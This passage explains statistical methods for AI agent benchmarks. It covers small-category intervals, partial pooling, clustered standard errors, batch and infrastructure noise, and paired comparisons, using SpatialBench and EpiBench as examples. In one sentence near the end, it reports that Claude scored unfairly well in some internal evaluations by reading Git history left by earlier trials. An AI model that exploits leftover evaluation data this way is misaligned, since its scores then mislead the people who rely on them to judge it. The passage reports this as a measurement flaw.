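For scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo also recommends calculating the t interval on the log-odds scale, which replaces μ with the logarithm of μ/(1 − μ), and then converting the limits back. The converted limits stay between 0 and 1, and the interval is longer on the side with more room. In the simulations of such scores, the interval contained the true μ 95 percent of the time at every benchmark size from 15 to 100 items. The method needs a fallback when every item gives the same result, and evalstats uses the Clopper–Pearson interval in that case.

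On SpatialBench-Long, the methods give these intervals for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which scored 11.1 percent:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| t interval over items | −1.1% to 23.3% |
| Bootstrap over items | 1.4% to 23.6% |
| Wilson, all 72 runs | 5.7% to 20.4% |
| Wilson, effective sample size of 29 | 4.0% to 27.2% |
| Beta-binomial model | about 4% to 27% |
| t interval on the log-odds scale | 3.5% to 30.1% |

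The last three intervals include rates well above 25 percent, which the others exclude. Any of the three would be better here than the plain t interval. The Wilson interval on the effective sample size is the easiest to explain and needs no prior, so it is a good default for a score within about 10 points of 0 or 100 percent, or for a benchmark with fewer than about 20 items. If every run has the same result, it is more honest to use the number of items as the sample size and report only the informative limit. For an agent that fails all 21 runs on seven items, that means reporting a success rate of up to about 35 percent.

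## Intervals for categories of tasks

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of work, so developers often report each category of task, or *stratum*, separately. Workman and colleagues sort SpatialBench's problems into seven categories and repeat the same two stages inside each one. They use only that category's pass rates to calculate a new mean, a new standard deviation and a new t multiplier. Opus-4.5 got these results:

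| Category | Items | t multiplier | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control | 20 | 2.093 | 21.7% | 4.7 to 38.7 |
| Normalization | 7 | 2.447 | 61.9% | 16.8 to 100.0 |
| Dimensionality reduction | 15 | 2.145 | 51.1% | 25.1 to 77.1 |
| Clustering | 21 | 2.086 | 33.3% | 14.1 to 52.5 |
| Cell typing | 39 | 2.024 | 35.9% | 22.2 to 49.6 |
| Differential expression | 26 | 2.060 | 37.2% | 19.2 to 55.2 |
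| Spatial analysis | 17 | 2.120 | 52.9% | 30.2 to 75.7 |

The benchmark's inventory lists 22 clustering problems and 18 spatial ones, but the published percentages fit only totals of 21 and 17. One of the 146 problems therefore seems to be missing from the category results.

### Seven normalization problems

Normalization adjusts raw measurements so that scientists can compare them between cells. Opus-4.5 made 21 attempts at these problems, and 61.9 percent of 21 is 13 passes. There are nine ways to spread 13 passes over seven items with three runs each, and only one gives the published interval: four items passed every time, one passed once and two never passed. The squared distances from the mean then add up to

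4 × 0.381² + 1 × 0.286² + 2 × 0.619² = 1.429

Dividing by 6 gives a variance of 0.238, so s is 0.488 and the standard error is 0.488/√7, or 18.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.447 gives a margin of 45.1 points. The calculated upper limit is 107.0 percent, which Workman and colleagues cut to 100.

An interval this wide is almost useless for ranking models. Opus-4.5 leads SpatialBench overall but ties for fifth among the seven models on normalization, where GPT-5.2 is first with 76.2 percent and GPT-5.1 is last with 52.4 percent. GPT-5.2 passed only five more of its 21 runs than GPT-5.1, and every model's interval contains all seven models' scores. Replacing one problem that GPT-5.1 always fails with one it always passes would add 14 points to its score and lift it to a tie for third.

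Le and colleagues rank models on an even smaller group in TxBench-PP. Seven of its problems ask whether to advance a drug candidate or which one to prioritize, and the ranking uses the six that allow a complete comparison of the models. Claude Opus 4.8, first overall, came last on these six with 4 passes in 18 runs, and the ranking of the 11 models was almost unrelated to their overall ranking. They conclude that overall scores don't reliably predict performance on such decisions. That may be true, but the t margin for 4 passes over six items is between 18 and 42 points, depending on how the passes were distributed across the items. Noise that large would weaken the correlation between the two rankings even if the same skill determined both scores.

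### More runs and more agents don't add items

EpiBench's results for ChIP-seq, a method for finding where proteins attach to DNA, seem to rest on far more data. Muralidharan and colleagues combined all 16 pairings of model and harness, which made 480 attempts. But these were attempts at only ten problems, so the interval has nine degrees of freedom. The last column shows the margin that pooling the runs would give:

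| Type of assay | Items | Runs | Pass rate | 95% interval | Pooled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUT&Tag/CUT&RUN | 47 | 2,256 | 34.0% | 25.9 to 42.2 | ±2.0 |
| Methylation-seq | 25 | 1,200 | 33.3% | 19.7 to 47.0 | ±2.7 |
| ChIP-seq | 10 | 480 | 30.6% | 9.1 to 52.2 | ±4.1 |
| ATAC-seq | 24 | 1,152 | 22.8% | 10.4 to 35.2 | ±2.4 |

With 48 runs per problem, random variation between runs accounts for at most about 3 percent of the variance among the average scores on the ten ChIP-seq problems. Unlimited reruns would shrink the margin of error only from about 21.5 points to 21.2. Testing more agents would change which agents the average describes but would not increase the number of problems.

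Pooling the runs can make a gap between categories look much more certain than it is. The pass rate on CUT&Tag/CUT&RUN problems is 11.2 points higher than on ATAC-seq problems. Since the two categories contain different items, the variance of the gap is the sum of the variances of the two pass rates, which gives an interval from about −3 to 26 points. Pooling the runs would give an interval from 8 to 14 points.

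Agreement among agents can be misleading for the same reason. In scBench, Workman and colleagues found that the task categories had the same order of difficulty for seven of eight models. But all eight attempted the same problems, so an unusually easy set in one category would have raised all of their scores there. A second benchmark with new problems is better evidence. Normalization was the easiest category in scBench, averaging 70.4 percent, and for all seven models in SpatialBench. Quality control was second easiest in scBench, at 55.3 percent, but the hardest for six of the seven SpatialBench models.

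### Forty-nine intervals at once

SpatialBench's table of task categories has 49 intervals, one for each of seven models in each of seven categories. Even if every interval had exactly 95% coverage, two or three would miss their true values on average, and readers couldn't tell which. The real number is probably higher, because coverage falls when there are few items and scores are near 0 or 100 percent. Misses also tend to occur together. For example, if the seven normalization problems happen to be unusually easy, several models' intervals will be too high at once.

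The traditional remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of intervals. For 49 intervals, this keeps the chance that any of them misses its true value below 5 percent, provided each interval's coverage is accurate. The multiplier for normalization rises from 2.4 to 5.9, which increases Opus-4.5's margin to about 110 points, more than the whole scale.

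A single F test of whether a model's categories differ at all is more useful. It compares the spread of the category averages with the spread of items within categories. Applied to the published intervals, it gives a p-value of about 0.2 for Opus-4.5, so chance alone could easily have produced differences as large as those in its table. For GPT-5.2, which ranges from 10.0 percent on quality control to 76.2 percent on normalization, the p-value is below 0.01, so at least some of the differences are probably real.

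The top score in each category needs particular caution, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly lucky. Workman and colleagues point out that Sonnet-4.5 has the highest accuracy on dimensionality reduction, but it passed 24 of 45 runs and Opus-4.5 passed 23. In scBench, they write that one laboratory platform, MissionBio, "inverts rankings", partly because Grok-4 scored 24.7 percent on it and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0. That 1.7-point gap is much smaller than the best model's 4.5-point lead across all 394 scBench problems.

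### What else differs between categories

Even when the difference between two categories' scores is estimated precisely, something other than the category may explain it. In EpiBench, 17 of the 24 ATAC-seq problems are downstream analysis, compared with 7 of the 47 CUT&Tag/CUT&RUN problems. The low ATAC-seq score could be due to the assay, the kind of task or the dataset. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their assay results "descriptive summaries".

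SpatialBench has the same difficulty with its five laboratory platforms. Opus-4.5 scored 43.5 percent on AtlasXomics and 27.9 percent on Seeker. None of the AtlasXomics problems cover normalization, dimensionality reduction or spatial analysis, the three categories where Opus-4.5 did best. If Opus-4.5 had scored its category average on every problem, it would have scored about 32 percent on AtlasXomics and 40 percent on Seeker, so the mix of tasks can't explain Seeker's lower score. All 43 Seeker problems use ovary tissue, and no other platform's problems do, so the results can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the tissue. The 16-point gap also has a margin of error of about 22 points.

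A t interval doesn't include any of this uncertainty. Only a different set of problems would help, such as one that repeats the same tasks on the same tissue measured with two platforms.

### Putting the categories back together

A laboratory that mostly needs cell typing may want an overall score that gives cell typing more weight. Let W₁ to W_H be the weights of H categories, adding up to 1. The weighted score and its standard error are

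μ̂_W = W₁μ̂₁ + … + W_Hμ̂_H

SE² = W₁²s₁²/n₁ + … + W_H²s_H²/n_H

where each category has its own mean, variance and number of items. Weighting by the number of items (W = n_h/n) gives the usual benchmark score. Weighting categories equally (W = 1/H) gives each normalization problem more than five times the influence of a cell-typing problem.

The t multiplier needs one number for the degrees of freedom, although the categories have different numbers of items. Satterthwaite's approximation is the usual choice. It squares the total variance and divides it by the sum of each category's squared contribution over n_h − 1. In Python, with standard errors worked out from the published intervals:

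```python
n     = np.array([20, 7, 15, 21, 39, 26, 17])
score = np.array([21.7, 61.9, 51.1, 33.3, 35.9, 37.2, 52.9])
se    = np.array([8.1, 18.4, 12.1, 9.2, 6.8, 8.7, 10.7])

for W in (n / n.sum(), np.full(7, 1 / 7)):
    v = (W * se)**2                              # each category's contribution
    df = v.sum()**2 / (v**2 / (n - 1)).sum()
    margin = stats.t.ppf(0.975, df) * np.sqrt(v.sum())
    print((W * score).sum(), margin)             # about 38.6 ± 7.1, then 42.0 ± 8.6
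```

Weighting the categories equally raises Opus-4.5's score by about three points and widens its interval. The seven normalization problems contribute 39 percent of the variance, compared with 6 percent under item weights. Adding seven more normalization problems would lower the standard error from 4.2 to about 3.8 points, while adding seven more cell-typing problems would hardly change it.

The choice of weights can matter much more when categories have very different sizes. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. It scored about 47 percent on coding and 84 percent on reasoning, so the item-weighted average is 78 percent and the equal-weighted average is about 66 percent. They warn that averaging the domains first doesn't give a reliable standard error. The formula above does give one for the equal-weighted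 average, about 0.7 points, if coding and reasoning are the only domains of interest.

If the categories instead represent a wider range of work, the uncertainty is much larger. Milletarì and Kundu suggest repeating the variance calculation one level up, with each category as a single observation. In their results, an AI model averaged 51.8 percent on five business scenarios, such as retail and booking, with about 100 tasks each. Its scores ranged from 45.7 to 64.0 percent. The margin is about 3.0 points for these five scenarios. For business scenarios in general, there are only five observations, so the multiplier is 2.776 and the margin is about 9.2 points. The second margin also assumes that the five are a fair sample of business scenarios.

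The recombination formula can also narrow the interval around an ordinary item-weighted score. The usual t interval treats the number of items from each category as random. If the benchmark's authors fixed those numbers in advance, differences between category averages don't add to the uncertainty, so the formula leaves them out. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard result that sampling large categories in proportion to their size is at least as precise as sampling from the whole set at random. The gain is largest when items within a category have similar results.

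Fogliato and colleagues estimated the accuracy of image classifiers after grouping images by how likely the classifier was to be right. On some datasets, this was as precise as ordinary random sampling while using about a tenth as many labelled images, and on others it made no difference. Task categories usually predict success less well. For Opus-4.5, differences between categories account for only 6 percent of the variation between items, and combining the category estimates cuts the margin of error from 7.12 points to 7.06. For GPT-5.2, the interval is about 5 percent narrower. The calculation also needs at least two items in every category, so EpiBench's single visualization problem would have to be moved to another category.

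### Partial pooling

For a category with seven items, a better estimate can use the other categories too. Treating them all as equally hard would ignore real differences, while estimating each one alone gives very noisy scores. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves each category's score toward the overall mean, and moves the noisiest scores furthest. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, explain it with a hierarchical model in which the true category averages come from a common normal distribution. If σ is the standard deviation of that distribution, the estimate for a category is

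w × its own score + (1 − w) × overall mean, where w = σ² / (σ² + SE²)

For Opus-4.5, σ is roughly 6.6 points, based on the published results. Its normalization score has a standard error of 18.4 points, so w is only 0.11 and the estimate falls from 61.9 percent to about 41. Its cell typing score has a standard error of 6.8 points, and the estimate rises only from 35.9 percent to about 37. GPT-5.2's scores vary more across categories, with a σ of about 13 points, and its normalization score has a smaller standard error of about 14 points. Its w for normalization is therefore higher, about 0.46, and the estimate falls from 76 percent to about 55.

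Gelman and colleagues tested partial pooling in a simulation based on coaching programmes at eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points and the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18, so the noise was larger than the real differences, much as it is for Opus-4.5. Ordinary comparisons between schools were statistically significant 7 percent of the time, and only 63 percent of those correctly identified the school with the larger effect. With partial pooling, only 0.5 percent of comparisons were significant, but 89 percent of those were correct.

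An estimate of 41 percent for Opus-4.5 on normalization is probably too low, because the simple model treats the categories as interchangeable even though normalization was also the easiest category in scBench. A model that included the scBench results would pull the score down less. Treating σ as known would also make an interval based on the formula too narrow, since seven categories give only a rough estimate of σ. A full Bayesian model accounts for that uncertainty but needs a prior for σ.

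That prior can determine the result for a small category. Luettgau and colleagues recommend partial pooling for small samples and suggest at least 20 to 30 data points per group for t-tests. In their coding and reasoning example, the prior for σ has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50 percent. This prior hardly affects domains with thousands of items, but it would move a seven-item category's estimate almost all the way to the overall mean. A model for repeated runs also needs a level for items, because otherwise it would count the 21 normalization runs as 21 separate items. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes such a structure, with responses grouped into items and items into larger groups.

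### Groups formed by what the agent did

All these methods assume that an item's category doesn't depend on how the agent performs. Workman and colleagues also group SpatialBench runs by the number of steps the agent took, and for Opus-4.5 the pass rate rises with each group:

| Steps | Runs | Pass rate | Published standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 26.0% | 3.5 points |
| 2–3 | 157 | 45.9% | 4.0 |
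| 4–5 | 73 | 47.9% | 5.8 |
| 6 or more | 42 | 50.0% | 7.7 |

These standard errors match the binomial formula for independent runs. For the first row, √(0.26 × 0.74 / 154) is 3.5 points. The calculation therefore ignores which runs belong to the same problem, unlike the intervals in the rest of the paper. With three runs per problem, the correct standard errors could be up to √3 times as large. The 24-point gap between the first and last rows is 2.8 standard errors with the published figures but could be as little as 1.6 with the correct ones.

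Correct standard errors still wouldn't show that taking more steps helps. Workman and colleagues interpret the rise as a capacity for productive exploration, but the groups may contain different problems. Opus-4.5 might answer in one step mainly when it overlooks a difficulty, and take six steps mainly on problems that are long but straightforward. Three runs of one problem can also fall into three different groups, so "problems that take six or more steps" isn't a fixed population from which new items could be drawn.

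Medical researchers have long warned about this kind of grouping. In *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, Hirji and Fagerland (2009) call a subgroup proper if it depends on patients' characteristics at the start of a trial, and improper if it depends on something that happened afterwards. One of their examples is a heart-disease trial that compares the severity of chest pain only among survivors. If a treatment keeps very ill patients alive, it can appear to make chest pain worse.

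An evaluator could instead compare runs of the same problem that took different numbers of steps, which at least removes differences between problems. A stronger test would randomly assign step limits. To find out whether agents struggle with long problems, the evaluator could sort the problems beforehand by how many steps an expert needed.

Choosing groups after seeing the scores causes a similar problem. Le and colleagues contrast four TxBench-PP task types that averaged 57 percent with four that averaged 24. They explain that tasks in the first group usually require a single value or decision, while those in the second require the agent to choose a subset of many candidates. This explanation is plausible, but they formed it after seeing the scores. If 14 categories were equally hard, with seven items each and item averages as spread out as those for ChIP-seq in EpiBench, the top four would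 still beat the bottom four by about 25 points on average. Testing agents on new problems, sorted by the same rule before any agent attempts them, would show how much of the 33-point gap is real.

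## When items are not independent

The t interval assumes that items are independent of one another. It makes no such assumption about the runs of one item, because the calculation first averages them into a single pass rate. Items i and j are independent if knowing the agent's pass rate on i wouldn't help anyone predict its pass rate on j, beyond what the population average already indicates. If it would help, the two pass rates have a covariance, and every covariance adds to the variance of the aggregate accuracy:

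Var(μ̂) = (sum of Var(pᵢ) over all items + sum of Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j) / n²

The standard error in the t interval covers only the first sum. For SpatialBench's 146 items, that sum has 146 terms and the second has 21,170, so even small covariances can matter. An average correlation of 0.01 between items would more than double the variance.

### How items become related

Benchmark authors often write many items from one data source. In Workman and colleagues' published inventory of SpatialBench, ten of the cell-typing problems use brain tissue measured on the AtlasXomics platform. Five of them ask for the marker genes of a cell type, such as astrocytes or neurons, and four ask which clusters of cells belong to a type. An agent that misreads how the data files store gene activity could fail all ten.

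The benchmark comes from about six combinations of tissue and platform: ovary on Seeker, bone on Visium, kidney on Xenium, brain on MERFISH, and brain and liver on AtlasXomics. The exact group sizes are uncertain because the inventory's counts by platform, task, tissue and grader each add up to 147, while the stated total is 146. The extra problem is probably in MERFISH, because the published MERFISH scores fit 18 problems and the inventory lists 19.

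Items can also be variants of one template. The 2,500 questions in the mathematics benchmark MGSM are 250 questions, each in ten languages. Paraphrased prompts cause the same problem in research on emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster. For one measurement, counting each row of data separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

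Several items may depend on the same decision. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that some failures recur across related EpiBench items, so scores partly reflect "repeated tests of the same underlying decisions". For example, the program Bismark writes two rows for each CpG, a place in DNA that can carry a methyl group. An agent that treats the rows as separate sites miscalculates coverage and the differences between samples, so it can fail several of the 25 methylation items.

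Items are dependent when including one makes the benchmark more likely to include the other, as when an author obtains a dataset and writes ten problems about it. Similar items can be independent. If two scientists independently contribute problems that both need Bismark, the overlap is some evidence that such problems are common in the population.

Economists usually justify adjusting standard errors for clustering by saying that results within a cluster are correlated. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the decision should depend on how researchers sampled the data and assigned treatments. By that reasoning, a laboratory that uses only SpatialBench's six data sources can treat them as fixed categories, but they are a small sample of clusters for the broader question in the benchmark paper's title, whether agents can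 analyze "Real-World Spatial Biology Data".

Measuring how similar the items are also can't establish whether an agent's scores on them are correlated. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports a Hopkins statistic above 0.6 for every benchmark examined. This statistic is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for tightly grouped ones. The points here were numerical representations of the prompts' meaning, so the result indicates only that the prompts form groups.

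### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends a *clustered standard error* for benchmarks with related questions. It keeps the covariances between items in the same cluster and assumes that those between clusters are zero:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (pᵢ − μ̂)(pⱼ − μ̂) )

SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum runs over all pairs of different items that share a cluster, counting each pair in both orders. A product is positive if the agent did better than average on both items or worse than average on both, and negative if it did better on one and worse on the other. When items in a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the result is close to SE. When all the items in each cluster have the same pass rate, each cluster counts as a single observation.

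Apart from a negligible difference between n and n − 1, the formula is equivalent to adding up the deviations in each cluster, squaring each total, summing the squares, taking the square root and dividing by n.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text. The last column follows from the published figures if all clusters in a benchmark are the same size:

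| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP's ratio of 3.05 means that its 9,622 questions give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and scores within a passage are weakly correlated, so the adjustment makes little difference. Agent benchmarks tend to have far fewer clusters than these three, which each have hundreds, and more items in each cluster. A weak correlation therefore increases the standard error more and is harder to measure.

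### A small correlation in six large groups

Suppose SpatialBench's 146 items formed six equal groups of about 24, with a correlation of 0.05 between items in the same group. That is a weak relationship. If an agent always or never solves each item and solves 38 percent overall, its chance of solving an item is 41 percent when it has solved another item in the group and 36 percent when it has failed that item. The design effect is nevertheless

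1 + (24.3 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2

so the standard error is about 1.5 times as large. The t multiplier also increases. With six independent groups instead of 146 independent items, there are 5 degrees of freedom instead of 145, and the multiplier rises from 1.98 to 2.57. Together these make the interval about 1.9 times as wide. Opus-4.5's score of 38.4 percent would have an interval from about 25 to 52 percent, compared with the published 31 to 45.

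The actual groups are unequal, ranging from about 10 items to 43, which would raise the design effect to about 2.4. Writing more problems about the same tissues would help only a little. In the example with equal groups, 146 items are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, 292 would be equivalent to about 86, and no number of items could be equivalent to more than 120 (the number of groups divided by the correlation). If the same 146 problems were spread over 73 datasets, two in each, they would be equivalent to about 139.

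### Why few clusters are a problem

Workman and colleagues didn't publish scores for the six groups, but they did publish them for the five platforms. Those are enough to calculate a clustered standard error for Opus-4.5:

```python
m     = np.array([23, 18, 43, 32, 30])            # AtlasXomics, MERFISH, Seeker, Visium, Xenium
score = np.array([43.5, 42.6, 27.9, 39.6, 45.6])
G     = len(m)

mean = (m * score).sum() / m.sum()
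se   = np.sqrt(((m * (score - mean))**2).sum()) / m.sum()   # about 3.6
se   = se * np.sqrt(G / (G - 1))                            # about 4.0
print(mean, stats.t.ppf(0.975, G - 1) * se)                 # about 38.4 and 11.1
```

Before the correction in the second-to-last line, the clustered standard error is 3.6 points, the same as the ordinary one. This match is very weak evidence that items on the same platform are unrelated. Seeker alone contributes three quarters of the sum inside the square root, so a different score on one platform could have changed the result a lot. The best estimate of the correlation between items on the same platform is about zero, but its 95% interval extends to roughly 0.2, four times the value in the hypothetical example.

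The standard error also tends to be too small when there are few clusters. As with ordinary sample variances, the cluster totals lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Multiplying by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of clusters, corrects this when the clusters are the same size. Many programs then use 1.96 as the multiplier, which adds a second error. If the clusters are equal in size and their means are normally distributed, an interval with neither correction has this coverage:

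| Clusters | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | 81% |
| 6 | 87% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 50 | 94% |

Unequal clusters usually make coverage worse. Cameron and Miller (2015) set out the standard methods for economists in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the guide for a minimum of about 50 clusters. *GYROval* also gives false-alarm rates of 8 to 12 percent, instead of the intended 5 percent, for tests with 11 to 20 clusters. Even 50 clusters may not be enough, since Cameron and Miller warn in slides from 2022 that intervals can be too short even with many clusters.

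Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness when they simulated grouped questions from their beta-binomial model. On small benchmarks, the ordinary and clustered intervals both contained the true accuracy less often than they should. Only the Bayesian interval based on that model had the right coverage at every size they tested. The simulation favored this interval, however, because the data came from exactly the distributions it assumes.

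### What to do with five or six clusters

The simplest remedy is to treat each cluster as one observation, as with the five business scenarios, and calculate a t interval from the cluster means. For Opus-4.5, the five platform scores average 39.8 percent and have a standard deviation of 7.0 points, so the interval is

39.8 ± 2.776 × 7.0/√5 = 39.8 ± 8.7

This gives every platform equal weight, whereas the benchmark's own score gives Seeker more than twice the weight of MERFISH. The closest equivalent for the item-weighted score is the corrected clustered interval of ±11.1. The two margins differ mostly because Seeker has the most items and the lowest score. Either margin is more suitable than the published ±7.1 for a claim about new platforms, but both are rough because there are only five clusters.

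Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available frequentist method for clustered data of this kind, but economists often use a *wild cluster bootstrap*. To test a possible true score, this method subtracts it from every item's pass rate. It then picks clusters at random, flips the sign of every difference in them, and recalculates the ratio of the mean difference to its clustered standard error. It repeats this many times and compares the actual ratio with the simulated ones. The interval consists of all the scores this test doesn't reject.

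The method has worked well in simulations with few clusters, but it can't produce a useful 95% interval from five platforms. There are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose the signs, and reversing all five leaves the size of the ratio unchanged. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. With six clusters, the smallest p-value is 0.031 and an interval becomes possible. An ordinary bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, as in the Python library *evalci* (2026), keeps related items together but still has only five clusters to draw from.

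A hierarchical model can estimate the variation between clusters, between items and between runs in one step. With only five or six clusters, the result depends heavily on the prior, as it does with small task categories, so the model is a good choice mainly when earlier benchmarks provide some evidence about how much clusters differ. Otherwise, the t interval on cluster means is easier to explain and check. Collecting a few problems from each of many new datasets would improve the estimate more than any of these methods.

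### When the experiment itself links the items

Results on independent items can still be related if something goes wrong while the agent is attempting them. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can cause several runs to fail together. Leftover data can also raise scores, as when Claude gained an unfair advantage in some of Anthropic's internal evaluations by reading the Git history from earlier trials. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), a shared store of software containers let edits made under one experimental condition appear in the evaluation of another. Giving each job a private store fixed this.

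Running many attempts at once can slow all of them. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes how parallel runs of Terminal-Bench 2 share network bandwidth, which slows the downloads that nearly every task needs and leaves the agent less time to work. The lost time matters because the benchmark's time limits are tight. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18 percent in the Gemini CLI harness to 68 percent in Claude Code. A period of slow downloads could therefore turn many passes into failures.

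If a slow server lowers every pass rate by five points, the mean falls by five points but the spread around it stays the same, so the t interval over items is no wider. Suppose conditions shift the whole score up or down from one batch to the next, with a standard deviation of σ_b. If an evaluator runs complete rounds of the benchmark and divides them equally among B batches, the variance becomes

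Var(μ̂) = (τ² + q/K)/n + σ_b²/B

More items and more runs in the same batch reduce only the first term. For GPT-5.5 on EpiBench, a σ_b of 2 points would have these effects:

| | Item-sampling margin | Run-to-run margin |
|---|---|---|
| No batch effect | ±8.7 points | ±2.9 |
| All three rounds in one batch | ±9.5 | ±4.9 |
| One round in each of three batches | ±9.0 | ±3.7 |

The batch effect barely changes the item-sampling interval, which is already wide, but makes the run-to-run interval much too narrow. It is therefore most likely to mislead a developer who tests an old prompt on Monday and a new one on Tuesday. Running both prompts on the same days, in alternating order, keeps a slow day from lowering only one prompt's score.

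Spreading rounds over time can also expose a batch effect. Without one, the scores of complete rounds should have a standard deviation of √(q/n), which is 2.6 points for GPT-5.5 on EpiBench. A round that scores ten points below the others is worth investigating. A σ_b of 2 points would raise the standard deviation only to 3.2, too small a change to detect from three rounds. On a benchmark of 500 similar items, the same σ_b would raise the standard deviation from 1.2 to 2.3, and about ten rounds would probably reveal it. Each batch should include every item, because if half the items run on one day and half on the next, a bad day can't be distinguished from a difficult set of items.

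### How much the infrastructure matters

The most careful measurements come from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting killed a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended memory, and the most generous had no cap. Between those two settings, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 0.5 percent of attempts, and the score rose by 6 percentage points.

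Fewer crashes explain only part of the increase. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure errors to 2.1 percent, but the score changed no more than it could have by chance, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. The extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before. On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, this exhausts the memory before they write any code for the solution.

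Other studies also found that scores rise when agents get more time or memory, though by different amounts. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks that had repeatedly timed out. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2 under the standard time limit. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long, so it was mainly due to Terminus-2 being slower. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where scores rose by 1.54 points when Anthropic gave agents five times as much memory (227 problems, ten runs each).

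These experiments changed settings on purpose, so they don't measure how much scores vary from day to day under one setting, and there is little evidence on that. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they didn't measure the effect. They recommend running public coding benchmarks at several times on several days. Anthropic seems to have done something similar for Claude Opus 4.6. According to a note in Buchanan and colleagues' references, the model's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score came from 5 to 15 runs per task in staggered batches.

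The same precaution helps with outside services. If a provider replaces the model behind an interface halfway through an evaluation, or updates a language model that grades the answers, the results of every later run may shift together. Recording the exact version and time of each run makes these changes easier to find. To check for a change in the grader, the evaluator can also regrade old transcripts and compare the verdicts, without rerunning the agent. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show whether evaluators must rerun the agents (a change in the first number) or only regrade the existing runs (a change in the second).

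Repeating a benchmark on different days can't reveal a fault that is always present. A bug in shared grading code affects every round equally, and so does a memory limit that is too low. To detect a low memory limit, the evaluator has to change it and see whether the score changes. Terminal-Bench 4.0's maintainers followed Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks should need, then chose limits that didn't affect the score. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

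## Comparing two agents on the same items

In EpiBench, GPT-5.5 scored 45.0 percent in the Pi harness and 39.9 percent in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The 95% intervals, 36.3 to 53.7 and 31.6 to 48.3, mostly overlap. Muralidharan and colleagues cite this kind of overlap in concluding that the leading agents "form a broad tier rather than a stable ordering". They may be right about the tier, but two agents can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap.

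### Why overlap is a poor test

Anyone who waits for two agents' 95% intervals to separate before concluding that the agents differ will miss many real differences. Suppose the agents have the same standard error, SE, and each attempted a different set of items. Their intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 2 × 1.96 × SE, or 3.92 SE. The variances of independent scores add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × SE. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level (its own 95% interval excludes zero) once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × SE, or 2.77 SE.

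For GPT-5.5 in the two harnesses, this calculation gives a standard error of √(4.38² + 4.23²), or 6.1 points, and a margin of 12.1 points. This margin is still too wide, because both agents attempted the same 106 problems. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard problems, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes.

Intervals that don't overlap can also mislead if they are too narrow. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) compares several configurations of an agent on the same 50 tasks, with five runs of each. It notes that the comparisons are paired, but relies on pooled Wilson intervals that don't overlap and on gains of 8 and 12.6 points that are large compared with the variation between runs. Neither the intervals nor the variation between runs accounts for the choice of tasks. If a configuration gains 8 points because it always solves four tasks that the old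 one never solved, and loses none, the 95% interval for the gain is 0.2 to 15.8 points. If it gains nine tasks and loses five, the gain is still 8 points, but the interval is −7 to 23.

### Subtracting item by item

The remedy is to subtract the two agents' pass rates on each item and apply the usual t interval to the differences:

dᵢ = p_A,i − p_B,i

d̄ ± t(0.975, n − 1) × s_d / √n

Here d̄ is the mean of the n differences and s_d is their standard deviation. In Python, with the pass rates of both agents listed in the same item order:

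```python
d = p_pi - p_codex                          # one difference per item
se = d.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(n)
margin = stats.t.ppf(0.975, n - 1) * se
print(d.mean() - margin, d.mean() + margin)
```

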